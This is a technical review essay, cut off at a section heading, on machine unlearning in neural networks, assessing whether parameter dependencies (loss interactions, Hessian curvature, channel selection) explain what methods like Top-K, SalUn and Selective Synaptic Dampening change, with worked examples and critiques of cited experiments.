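# Can dependencies among parameters explain what unlearning changes inside a neural network?

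## What unlearning is and what an explanation of it would have to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Early work responded to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to demand the deletion of their personal data. Many researchers took that right to cover models trained on the data too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as still very much open to debate. Developers have since tried unlearning on copyrighted books, knowledge useful for building weapons, and examples that an attacker planted in the training data.

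A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds others called biases, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. The numbers that come out of a layer for a given input are its activations, and each position in that list is a unit, or neuron. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, the computer calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step usually changes most of the weights, and training takes thousands of steps. No training example is stored in its own place in the network,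 which is why, as Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can delete an example from a model the way one deletes a row from a database.

### The retrained model as the reference

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. The obvious way to remove the forget set's influence is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. But retraining takes a lot of compute, often too much to be practical, so unlearning methods aim to produce a similar model with less. Even *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), which argues for a different goal, calls the retrained model the "de facto gold standard".

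What does "similar" mean, exactly? Training is partly random, since both the starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run, so "the" retrained model is really a distribution over possible models. The standard definition, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, review, compares two distributions. For every set T of possible weights,

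Pr[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in T] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are indistinguishable. If ε is 0.1, either procedure may be at most about 11% likelier than the other to land in any given T, apart from the slack δ.

This definition doesn't require the model to get forgotten examples wrong, because the right score on the forget set depends on what else was in the training data. In *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly removed between 5% and 20% of the images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network retrained without them still classified about 85% of the removed images correctly, because it had learned the same classes from the remaining images. When Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased,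 but Not Gone*, removed one whole class from CIFAR-10, the retrained network scored 0% on that class.

Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate words for two goals: "untraining" for removing the influence of the listed examples, and "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind they represent, including unlisted examples. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter rule that would reserve "machine unlearning" for work that uses retraining as its baseline and rename the rest as suppression, editing, refusal and so on. Common usage is looser than either proposal. Much of the research on language models tries to remove a body of knowledge without an exact list of the documents it came from, and often has no retrained model for comparison.

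### What output tests miss

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) was an early paper to explain clearly why it is a problem to judge a network by its outputs. Suppose a digit recogniser has to forget the digit 9. Its developers remove the tenth output, so the network labels every picture of a 9 as a digit from 0 to 8. It now gets every 9 wrong, but the layers below the output respond to a 9 just as they did before. This is called suppression, because the information stays in the weights and something stops it from being expressed. Erasure removes the information from the weights.

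An output test measures only the end result of the computation. A network can be written as f(x) = g(h(x)), where g is the last layer and h is all the layers before it. If the network stops producing information about the forget set, the cause could be a change in h or a change in g, and the outputs alone don't show which. Yong and colleagues prove that even matching a retrained model's outputs perfectly does not determine the activations h(x). For example, rotating the retrained model's activations and building the reverse rotation into g changes h but leaves f unchanged.

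That construction also shows that the theorem establishes little on its own, since the rotated network contains no more information about the forget set than the retrained one does. The measurements in the paper are more troubling. Yong and colleagues compared activations with centered kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, a newly retrained network scored 0.800 against a group of ten other retrained networks, and the original network, before any unlearning, scored 0.580. A method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on the class to 0% and kept it at 98.98% on everything else. Its similarity score was 0.517, so by this measure its activations were further from those of the retrained networks than the original network's were.

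A low score, though, may mean either that old information persists or that the method scrambled the layer. Amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the recorded training updates that involved the forgotten data, also reached 0% accuracy but scored only 0.087. That score could as easily come from damage to the layer as from retained information.

Golatkar and colleagues define forgetting so as to rule out hidden leftovers of any sort. Suppose an attacker holds the weights w and may compute any function f of them (a "readout"). Let S be the unlearning procedure, D the full data, D_r the retain set, and S₀ some procedure that makes no use of the forget set. S has forgotten, as far as f can detect, if

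KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only when they coincide. They also prove that this quantity, for any f whatever, is never larger than the divergence between the two distributions of weights. Match those distributions and no readout can find anything.

This standard is demanding, and some researchers use a weaker one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, even if light further training can restore some of it. That may be enough for a company that only serves its model through an interface, but it is too weak to establish what changed inside the model, because a capability that counts as erased could still be in the weights.

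### Why subtracting the weights does not help

Because the weights can be inspected, one can subtract the original network's parameter vector from the unlearned network's. The difference is a complete record of what the unlearning method changed. One can also measure the distance from the unlearned network to a retrained one. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for evaluating unlearning on images, includes such a distance for each layer and treats smaller distances as better.

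Individual weights have no meaning on their own. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but moves its weight vector, possibly a long way. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) and *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) both criticize weight distance for this reason. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) notes that even retraining on the same data, in the same order, from the same starting weights can produce different weights because of random differences in rounding. Two good retrained models can therefore lie far apart, which makes the distance to either one hard to interpret.

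Forgetting is also not proportional to how far the weights move. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes an experiment that tests the network at points along a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. Unlearning appears only after the weights have moved past a threshold distance, and the network stops reproducing the target text before deeper measures of forgetting improve.

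Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, consider the opposite case, in which different training histories lead to the same weights. A training step follows the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. A trainer can therefore replace each batch that contains a forgotten example and arrive, up to a small error per step, at the same network. Because that network could have been trained with or without the forgotten data, Thudi and colleagues conclude that only the procedure can support a claim of unlearning, not the finished weights. They are concerned with a dishonest trainer who is obliged to delete someone's data, which is a narrower question than what a network stores, but their argument is still a reason not to infer a network's history from its weights.

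*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends weight distance on the grounds that distance measures are standard practice and well established in theory, where several analyses derive the difference in weights directly. Its examples use quadratic losses and linear models, which are simple enough to solve by formula. The defence is fair for those settings, but it does not extend to a deep network with thousands of interchangeable units.

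### The suggestion about dependencies

If changes to individual parameters mean little, the relations among them may mean more. Zuo and colleagues raise this possibility at the end of their paper. Their main method scores each parameter separately by the size of its gradient, slightly perturbs the highest-scoring ones, and then trains on the retain set. They concede that this analysis ignores dependencies between parameters, and they propose taking those dependencies into account when choosing parameters. Doing so, they write, would make it possible to "interpret and explain the effects of unlearning on different components of the model".

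They offer no argument or experiment for this, which is normal for a paragraph on future work. The idea is plausible, since a weight affects the output only in combination with other weights. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) remarks that existing work generally lacks mechanistic explanations of unlearning, and it is still an open question whether dependencies can supply them.

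It is really several questions, because Zuo and colleagues leave "dependency" undefined and the word has at least four senses:

- Interaction in the loss: how much a change in one weight affects the loss depends on the value of another weight.
- Statistical dependence: across many trained networks, or under a probability model of the weights, the value of one weight narrows down the value of another.
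- Connection between layers: one weight helps to produce an activation that another weight then multiplies.
- Joint membership of one mechanism: several weights together carry out one identifiable computation, such as recalling a fact.

Two parameters can be dependent in one sense but not in another. For example, two weights on either side of a unit are connected through it, but they don't interact in the loss if the unit stays at zero for every available input. Two other weights may be correlated across training runs only because some runs lasted longer.

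To explain unlearning, a dependency among parameters should let us predict in advance which weights must change for the knowledge to go, what retained ability will suffer when they do, and whether the knowledge can come back. The last prediction distinguishes erasure from suppression. Finding a pattern in the weights afterwards is a weaker test, because with millions of parameters some pattern will always turn up. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) credits interpretability research, the study of how networks work internally, with two intuitions close to the first two predictions: that the difficulty of unlearning depends on where the network keeps the knowledge, and on how much structure that knowledge shares with the rest.

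### A description that fits and does not explain

Imagine a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. Input A is 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and input B does the same for a dog. The incoming weights are +1 and −1, so the hidden unit holds h = A − B. The cat output is h if that is positive and zero if not. The dog output is −h + b if that is positive and zero if not, with the bias b set to 0. A cat alone gives h = 1 and the network reports a cat, while a dog alone gives h = −1 and it reports a dog. (A picture with both gives h = 0 and no report at all, a defect the network has from the start.)

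Three engineers now try to make it forget dogs.

| Edit | Distance moved by the weights | Reports a cat alone? | Reports a dog alone? | Does resetting b to 0 bring dogs back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower b from 0 to −2 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Set the dog's incoming weight to 0 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Set both incoming weights to 0 | about 1.4 | No | No | No |

No output test on pictures of single animals can distinguish lowering the bias from cutting the dog's incoming weight. The distances are misleading, because the largest move leaves the dog signal fully intact.

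One could accurately describe the bias edit by saying that the output bias b fell by 2 and the other five parameters didn't change. One could add a true statement about dependence, such as that the two incoming weights take opposite signs every time someone trains this network. Neither statement is enough to predict that the network would respond to dogs again if someone reset b, that an edit half the size would have removed the dog signal from the hidden unit, or that disabling that unit would also stop the network from responding to cats. To predict those things, one has to know that cats and dogs share a hidden unit and that b acts as a gate after it.

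Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained networks much like this one, with sixteen features represented by four hidden numbers and two of the features, A and B, pointing in opposite directions. In a set of 30 such networks, removing B's direction from the hidden numbers more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the network to suppress B's output, with the hidden layer frozen, did not change A's error. Resetting the single bias on B's output then restored much of the network's ability to tell inputs with B from inputs without it, to a score of 0.820 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the hidden layer was trained at the same rate as the output layer, the same reset gave 0.501, so what could be recovered depended on which weights had been allowed to change. Even a failed reset does not prove that B was erased, because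 in related experiments, where training on the other outputs alone had weakened B's signal, more flexible predictors could still detect traces of it.

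## Choosing weights one at a time

Unlearning methods that perturb the weights usually add random noise to all of them and then train the network a little longer on the retain set. Zuo and colleagues tried to get the same effect by perturbing far fewer weights. Their main method, Top-K, perturbs the K weights that the network's output is most sensitive to. Their alternative, Random-k, perturbs a random k% of the weights.

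To measure sensitivity directly, one would have to change each weight in turn and record how far the output moved, which takes too long with millions of weights. Zuo and colleagues use gradients instead. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount μᵢ, the output F changes by approximately

ΔF ≈ Σᵢ (∂F/∂wᵢ) μᵢ.

If every μᵢ is the same, the weights with the largest gradients add most to the sum, so the size of the gradient, |∂F/∂wᵢ|, serves as each weight's sensitivity score. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of all the weights.

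The method then replaces each selected weight w with w + εw, where ε is a small number. If ε were 0.01, a weight of 2 would become 2.02. The last step is fine-tuning, which is ordinary training from the perturbed weights for 50 or 100 passes through the retain set.

The formula has a term for each weight and none for any pair of weights, so it misses interactions, such as the extra effect of changing two weights that multiply each other. (For the loss, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian measure that extra effect.)

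The score also doesn't match the perturbation. It is right if every weight changes by the same amount, but w + εw changes each weight in proportion to its size. Substituting μᵢ = εwᵢ into the formula gives each weight a contribution of εwᵢ(∂F/∂wᵢ), so the matching score is the gradient times the weight. Top-K gives a high rank to a weight with a large gradient and a value near zero, even though the perturbation hardly changes that weight.

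### Forty-five weights against half a million

Zuo and colleagues ran their main experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10. They set K to 45, or about one weight in 250,000. Random-k perturbed 5% of the weights, or 0.558 million. These are the results when the network had to forget a random 10% of the training images:

| Method | Weights perturbed | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on retained images | Time |
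|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 45 | 80.14% | 97.19% | 193 s |
| Random-k | 0.558 million | 81.48% | 96.52% | 249 s |
| Retrained model | n/a | 84.8% | 100% | 1,040 s |

Both methods are much faster than retraining. The target for accuracy on the forgotten images is the retrained model's score, and Top-K falls 4.7 points below it while Random-k falls 3.3 below. Zuo and colleagues put Top-K ahead because they count lower accuracy as better. Random-k is also closer to the target when the forget set is 15% or 20% of the data, and Top-K is closer at 5%. CF-5, a simpler method that only fine-tunes the last five layers, scored 85.52% on the forgotten 10%, closer to the retrained model than either. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread across runs, so the order of Top-K and Random-k may be noise.

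Still, 45 weights did about as well as half a million. Does that mean those 45 weights have a special role in what the network forgot?

Selection by Top-K can't mean that a weight stored the forgotten images in particular, because Top-K doesn't use the forget set to choose weights. The algorithm computes gradients on a sample from the whole training set, and the paper states that this calculation is needed only once per model. If two people asked for the deletion of different photographs, Top-K would perturb the same 45 weights for both. Anything that separates the forgotten images from the others must therefore be introduced during fine-tuning.

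Fine-tuning may well account for most of the unlearning. When Zuo and colleagues varied K between 0 and 50, the results did not change much. They don't report the two controls that would settle the question: fine-tuning with no perturbation, and fine-tuning after perturbing 45 random weights. (Random-k is no substitute, since it perturbs over 12,000 times as many weights.) In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) also removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet18. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set, with no choice of weights, came within about 2 points of the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images.

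Besides the usual error on the retain set, the fine-tuning loss includes a penalty for any difference between the new and original networks' outputs on the forget set. Zuo and colleagues want the new network to resemble a retrained one, and they use the original as a stand-in because removing a little data barely changes a model. The penalty has a small weight, 0.1, but it works against the purpose of the method because it encourages the network to treat the forgotten images as it did before.

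The paper also leaves unclear which weights move during fine-tuning. The algorithm as written does not restrict the update to any subset, but the proof about running time sets the update of every weight outside the Top-K to zero. If all 11 million weights move for 50 passes through the data, the perturbation is a small change followed by long training, and the count of 45 is little evidence of where forgetting happened. If only the 45 move, they account for the whole change, which would be a remarkable result. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines localized unlearning as a method that changes only a chosen subset of the parameters. Top-K meets that definition only if the proof describes what the code did.

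Zuo and colleagues also offer an "unlearning degree" score as evidence. They train a second network to add slight noise to the forgotten images, so that the original classifier still gets them right and the unlearned one gets them wrong. The score is the difference between the two accuracies. Its maximum on CIFAR-10 is 90%, and Top-K reached 88.36%. But this method searches for noise that makes the two classifiers disagree, and it can succeed with any two classifiers that differ enough. Only the same search on retained images could show whether the disagreement is related to forgetting.

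### The collapse on GoogLeNet

Zuo and colleagues also tried replacing some of the weights selected by Random-k with weights from the sensitivity ranking. On ResNet18, VGG and DenseNet, accuracy on the retain set started lower than with either method alone but rose with fine-tuning. On GoogLeNet, accuracy never recovered, and the network entered what they call "a state of complete non-learning".

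GoogLeNet consists largely of Inception modules, in which several branches process the same input in parallel before the network joins their outputs. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the branches may differ in sensitivity and depend on one another's parameters, and that the mixture therefore damaged some of them badly. They present this as a guess, and they don't connect any other observation in their experiments with dependencies.

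The network may instead have collapsed because perturbing many highly sensitive weights at once was too large a change at this learning rate. DenseNet also counts somewhat against the guess, because it has many connected parameters, with each layer in a block receiving the outputs of all the earlier ones, and it didn't collapse. One could test the guess by perturbing the same number of equally sensitive weights, first inside a single branch and then across several. A graph of the connections between layers would help predict which branches should fail together. Without a test like this, the collapse shows that per-weight scores can pick a disastrous set of weights, but it doesn't show why that set was disastrous.

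### The same function with different scores

Gradient scores have a problem even without any perturbation. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply all its incoming weights and its bias by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large. If we also divide all its outgoing weights by 10, the two changes cancel, and the network computes exactly the same function as before.

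The gradients do change. Suppose the unit has an input of 1, one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, so the output is the product of the two weights.

| | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Output | Gradient for incoming | Gradient for outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| After | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.3 | 20 |

The gradient for the incoming weight equals the outgoing weight, so it falls tenfold. The gradient for the outgoing weight equals the activation, so it rises tenfold. With K = 1, Top-K would select the incoming weight before the change and the outgoing weight after it, although the two networks respond identically to every input. In a network with batch normalization, such as ResNet18, each unit's values are brought to a standard scale. Multiplying a filter's weights by 10 therefore leaves the function essentially unchanged without any compensating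 change, while the gradients for those weights fall tenfold.

The example shows that a high gradient score alone doesn't mean a weight holds more of the network's knowledge, since both networks hold the same knowledge but the ranking differs. It doesn't prove that gradient rankings are useless, because training settles on a particular scale and nobody rescales a network like this in practice. Multiplying the gradient by the weight avoids the problem, giving 6 for both weights in both rows. Equal scores also seem right here, since setting either weight to zero would cut the path.

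### Scores that use the forget set

Two methods from 2023 also score weights one at a time, but they use the forget set to do it.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, looks for weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. It measures importance with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which in practice, as *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes, means the square of each weight's gradient. Call a weight's importance to the forget set I_f and its importance to all the training data I_D. If I_f is greater than α × I_D, the method multiplies the weight by

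β = min(λ × I_D / I_f, 1),

and otherwise leaves it alone. The developer chooses α, which sets how specialised a weight must be before the method touches it, and λ, which sets how hard it shrinks. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forget set falls to a twentieth of its value, and a weight that is 5 times as important stays as it is. A simpler rule, setting every weight with any importance to the forget set to zero, would wreck the network, because most weights have some importance to both sets.

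Rescaling a unit doesn't affect this choice. If it multiplies a weight's gradient by ten, it multiplies the squared gradient by a hundred in both I_f and I_D, so their ratio stays the same. The method also does no fine-tuning, so any forgetting comes from shrinking the weights that the rule chose. That makes it a cleaner test of per-weight selection than Top-K.

The results of that test are mixed. Foster and colleagues found it competitive with methods that do retrain. When Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, it came within 1.6 points of the retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set but lost 11.6 points of test accuracy. When the forgotten images came from only two classes, it missed the retrained model's accuracy on them by 11.2 points on average, and results varied a lot between runs. The choice of score seems to matter little. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*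 replaces the squared gradients of the loss with the sensitivity of the output, which needs no labels, and reports that this works equally well.

A ratio of gradients still doesn't account for dependencies. Suppose two units detect the same face and the next layer takes the larger of their signals. Only the unit with the larger signal has a gradient, so the other unit's weights score zero. A method that shrinks the high-scoring weights disables the first unit, but the next layer then uses the second unit's signal instead. Predicting this requires knowing that the second unit's importance depends on the state of the first.

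Fan and colleagues introduced SalUn (Saliency Unlearning) in the same year. It ranks weights by the size of their gradient on the forget set and makes a mask, a list of which weights may change. It then gives each image in the forget set a random wrong label and trains on those images together with the retain set, updating only the weights in the mask. Unlike Top-K, SalUn chooses weights for each forget set and makes clear which ones it updates. But its ranking depends on scale because it uses the raw gradient.

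### Does it matter which weights one picks?

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tried to improve the choice of weights using ideas from research on memorization. They define a network as having memorized a training image to the extent that training on the image makes it more likely to label that image correctly. Some researchers had concluded that memorization happens in the last layers, while others had found the responsible weights scattered through the network. When Torkzadehmahani and colleagues reset the last layers and fine-tuned them, the network forgot poorly unless they reset almost all of it. Resetting the first layers made the network forget much better but lowered its test accuracy.

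They then compared two scores, the gradient and the gradient times the weight, each used to select either single weights or whole channels. A channel is one unit of a convolutional layer along with all its weights. In each case they reset about 15% of the weights and fine-tuned on the retain set. The forget set was a tenth of the training images, all from two classes. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each model's accuracy on the forgotten images was from the retrained model's.

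| | Gradient | Gradient × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 7.6 | 15.1 |
| Whole channels | 12.3 | 1.6 |

Either change alone made the result worse, but the two together made it much better, though test accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues adopted the combination as their method, Deletion by Example Localization. It is relevant here because selecting by channel is a crude way to respect a dependency, since weights that jointly produce one activation are selected or left out together. The researchers instead justify selecting by channel as a way to smooth out errors in the scores of single weights. That may be all it does, and they don't explain why it helps with one score and hurts with the other.

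To test whether the identity of the weights matters or only their number, the researchers built random masks with the same number of weights or channels in each layer as the real ones. With real masks, their own method missed the retrained model's accuracy by 2.9 points and SalUn's selection missed by 8.3. With random masks, the figures were 8.6 and 13.3, so choosing the right weights reduced the error by 5 to 6 points in both cases. They also tried computing scores on the whole training set, as Top-K does. For a random forget set this made little difference, with a gap of 1.7 points instead of 0.7. That partly justifies the approach of Zuo and colleagues, whose forget sets were all random. When the forget set contained images from two classes, scores computed on the forget set did better, especially on a test that tries to detect which images were in the training data.

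All of these measurements are of outputs. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (July 2026), Habbati, Merlo and colleagues examined what SalUn leaves inside the network. They had a ResNet18 forget one class at a time from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 finer classes. They ran SalUn's training with its own mask of half the weights, with a random mask of the same size, and with no mask, keeping everything else the same. They repeated this for ten classes and three random seeds on each dataset.

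On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% in all three conditions. A recovery attack then averaged the activations just before the output for five images of that class, and used closeness to this average to recognise other images of the class. It recognised 93.2% of them with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask. The same attack recognised 41.5% in a retrained network and 25.5% in an untrained one. A statistical test confirmed that the three conditions were equivalent to within 5 percentage points. By this measure, choosing weights by saliency did not help remove the class from the network.

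This is consistent with the 5-point advantage that Torkzadehmahani and colleagues found. They reset a smaller share of the weights and measured how closely the outputs matched those of a retrained model. The choice of which weights to reset can affect that match without affecting what someone could recover from the activations.

### Why the masks made no difference

Habbati and colleagues attribute their result to where the gradient is concentrated. Before any masking, the last two of the network's four blocks of layers, plus the output layer, account for about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget loss on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that any mask therefore steers an update that is already concentrated in the late layers. The gradient on the retain set has much the same distribution, which suggests that this concentration comes from the network and has little to do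 with the forgotten class.

But those layers also hold about 94% of a ResNet18's weights, so 92% of the squared gradient is roughly what an even spread would give. The final block and the output layer have slightly more squared gradient per weight than average, with about 75% of the weights and 83% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10. The practical conclusion still holds, but mostly because the late layers are so big that almost any large mask will fall mainly on them.

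The paper's claim about the masks has a similar weakness. Habbati and colleagues compared the masks that SalUn makes for different classes and describe them as heavily overlapping, which would mean that SalUn picks much the same weights for every class. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Two masks that each select a random half of the weights score 0.333. Masks for different CIFAR-10 classes scored 0.397, which is only slightly higher and means that about 57% of the weights in one mask were also in the other, compared with 50% by chance. Masks made from the forgotten images with scrambled labels scored 0.674 against the originals, so the selection depends quite strongly on which images are used. Much of the remaining difference between classes could be real specificity or noise, and comparing masks from two separate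 halves of one class's images would help distinguish the two. The recovery experiment does establish that the selection made no difference to what remained, whether or not it was specific to the class.

In a further experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer and let only the earlier layers change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so suppressing the class doesn't require changing the late layers. On CIFAR-100, though, the attack with five images recovered 59.0% of the class after these early changes, compared with 25.5% both after SalUn and in the retrained network. So which part of the network changed did affect recovery, even though the choice of individual weights didn't.

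Habbati and colleagues don't regard SalUn's 25.5% as erasure, because a simple classifier trained on the activations could still identify the class 92.5% of the time. But the same kind of classifier reached 87.4% on the network retrained without the class. Most of what it detects must therefore come from features the network learned from other images, and only the 5-point difference could be leftover knowledge.

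These experiments cover one architecture, two collections of small images and the removal of whole classes. They are closely relevant to Top-K, which Zuo and colleagues tested on the same architecture and CIFAR-10, but Zuo and colleagues removed random images, which Habbati and colleagues did not test. The results are much harder to extend to language models. An image classifier has a separate output for each class, where training on wrong labels can suppress that class, but a fact in a language model has no output of its own. The ResNet18 results do not show how widely the gradients for forgetting a fact would spread or whether the choice of weights would matter.

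## Dependence measured by the curvature of the loss

Gradient-based methods such as Top-K and SalUn score each weight as if all the others stayed fixed. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, shows how each weight's gradient changes as that weight moves (the diagonal entries) and as other weights move (the off-diagonal entries). Dependency here means a nonzero off-diagonal entry, or an interaction between two weights in the loss. Researchers often call the Hessian "curvature" because it describes how the loss bends around the current weights.

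### The removal update

Suppose a network has n training examples, F(w) is its average loss on all of them, and f(w) is its loss on one example that it has to forget. The average loss on the remaining examples is

R(w) = (nF(w) − f(w)) / (n − 1).

Retraining minimizes R. If the trained weights ŵ are a minimum of F, the gradient of F is zero there, so the gradient of R comes entirely from the forgotten example and equals −∇f/(n − 1). Let H be the Hessian of R at ŵ. For a small change Δ in the weights,

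R(ŵ + Δ) ≈ R(ŵ) − ∇f·Δ/(n − 1) + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The right-hand side is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means HΔ = ∇f/(n − 1). The new weights are therefore

w′ = ŵ + H⁻¹∇f/(n − 1).

The gradient ∇f points in the direction that raises the loss on the forgotten example fastest. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the step small, because removing one example among many moves the minimum only slightly. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions where the loss on the remaining examples curves little, shortens it where that loss curves sharply, and moves other weights to compensate.

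The derivation assumes that ŵ is a minimum. Otherwise the gradient of F is not zero, and a correct step would mix the removal of one example with further training on all the others. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction. If it is flat in some direction, H has no inverse, and if it curves downwards in some direction, the formula steps towards a maximum. The change must also be small enough for H to stay roughly constant.

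*Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (Mehta, Pal and colleagues, 2022) starts from this update and reviews a guarantee for it. The loss on the updated weights exceeds the true minimum by an amount that scales with √d/n², where d is the number of weights. The guarantee assumes strong convexity (the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), which deep networks don't satisfy.

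### Two weights that compensate for each other

Take a network with two weights, and leave out the factor 1/(n − 1) to keep the numbers readable. Let

H = [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]] and ∇f = (1, 0).

The second weight has no gradient on the forgotten example, so any score that uses only that gradient gives it zero. The diagonal approximation replaces both 1.8s with zero, so it also leaves the weight unchanged.

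| | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Fall in remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse | 2.63 | −2.37 | 1.32 |
| Diagonal approximation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Raising the first weight by 1 adds 1.8 to the second weight's gradient on the remaining data, and lowering the second weight by 0.9 cancels that increase. When the second weight compensates, the curvature of the remaining loss along the first weight falls from 2 to 2 − 1.8²/2 = 0.38, so the first weight can move by 1/0.38, or 2.63. The diagonal approximation ignores the second weight and gets 19% of the available improvement.

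This is about the best case for Zuo and colleagues' suggestion. We can predict from the interaction that a weight has to change even though the forgotten example has no gradient on it.

But the interaction depends on how we describe the weights. We could replace w₁ and w₂ with s = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and t = (w₁ − w₂)/√2, which turns the axes by 45 degrees. The new axes lie along the eigenvectors of H, so the off-diagonal entries are zero and the diagonal approximation is exact. The curvature is 3.8 along s and 0.2 along t, and the forget gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). Dividing each component by the curvature along its axis gives a step of 0.19 along s and 3.54 along t, which converts back to (2.63, −2.37), the same step as before.

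Every Hessian is symmetric, so a rotation like this always exists. Whether two weights interact therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the network. The destination of the step doesn't depend on that choice, and one combination of the weights remains 19 times flatter than another under any rotation. Stretching the axes does change the curvatures, as rescaling a ReLU unit changes its gradients. One way to avoid this problem is to compare two matrices. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a paper on Fisher information, treats unlearning as a generalized eigenproblem, a search for directions in which one matrix is large relative to another. If the two matrices are the curvature on the forget set and on the retain set, their ratios stay the same under any linear change of coordinates.

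The original coordinates are not quite arbitrary. A network applies its nonlinear functions to individual units, so the weights entering one unit belong together. But this grouping comes from the architecture, and anyone analyzing the Hessian has to supply it separately.

### Approximating a matrix that is too big to store

The Hessian of a ResNet18 with 11 million weights has about 121 trillion entries, which would fill some 480 terabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights, so researchers use approximations in practice.

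The usual first move is to replace the Hessian with the Fisher information, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-likelihood for labels drawn from the network's own predictions. This needs only first derivatives, and its curvature is never negative. It is still as large as the Hessian, so the next move is to drop entries. For a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the options look like this:

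| Approximation | Interactions it keeps | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for the layer | All within the layer | 1 trillion |
| One block per output unit | Those between weights entering the same unit | 1 billion |
| Kronecker-factored (K-FAC) | All within the layer, in simplified form | 2 million |
| Diagonal | None | 1 million |

K-FAC stores one matrix A of products of the layer's inputs and one matrix G of products of the gradients at its outputs, each averaged over the data. It estimates the interaction between two weights by multiplying the entry of A for their two inputs by the entry of G for their two outputs. This ignores any relation between the inputs and the gradients. In its usual form it also sets all interactions between layers to zero, including the one between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which multiply each other. (Mehta and colleagues take another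 route and select a subset of weights before inverting anything.)

Golatkar and colleagues tried the Newton step on unlearning in 2019. They first derived an update that gives a network exactly the weights retraining would produce when the loss is quadratic. They then trained logistic regression, a model with a single layer, 100 times with different random seeds, and the scrubbed and retrained weights had almost identical distributions. They had stopped training before it reached a minimum, and the match depended on a longer formula that accounts for training time.

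On deep networks, they found that the diagonal of the Fisher information was too poor an approximation for a full Newton step. They dropped the step and used the diagonal only to set how much random noise to add to each weight, adding more where the weight mattered less to the retain set. After this method was applied to a small convolutional network to forget 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class, the network misclassified 23.3% of them, close to the 19.3% for a retrained network. But its error on the retained images rose from 0% to 8.0%.

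The failed step is some evidence that interactions matter in real networks, but it isn't conclusive. Golatkar and colleagues give no figures for it, and a diagonal estimate can also fail simply because dividing by entries close to zero produces enormous steps.

### What influence functions estimate

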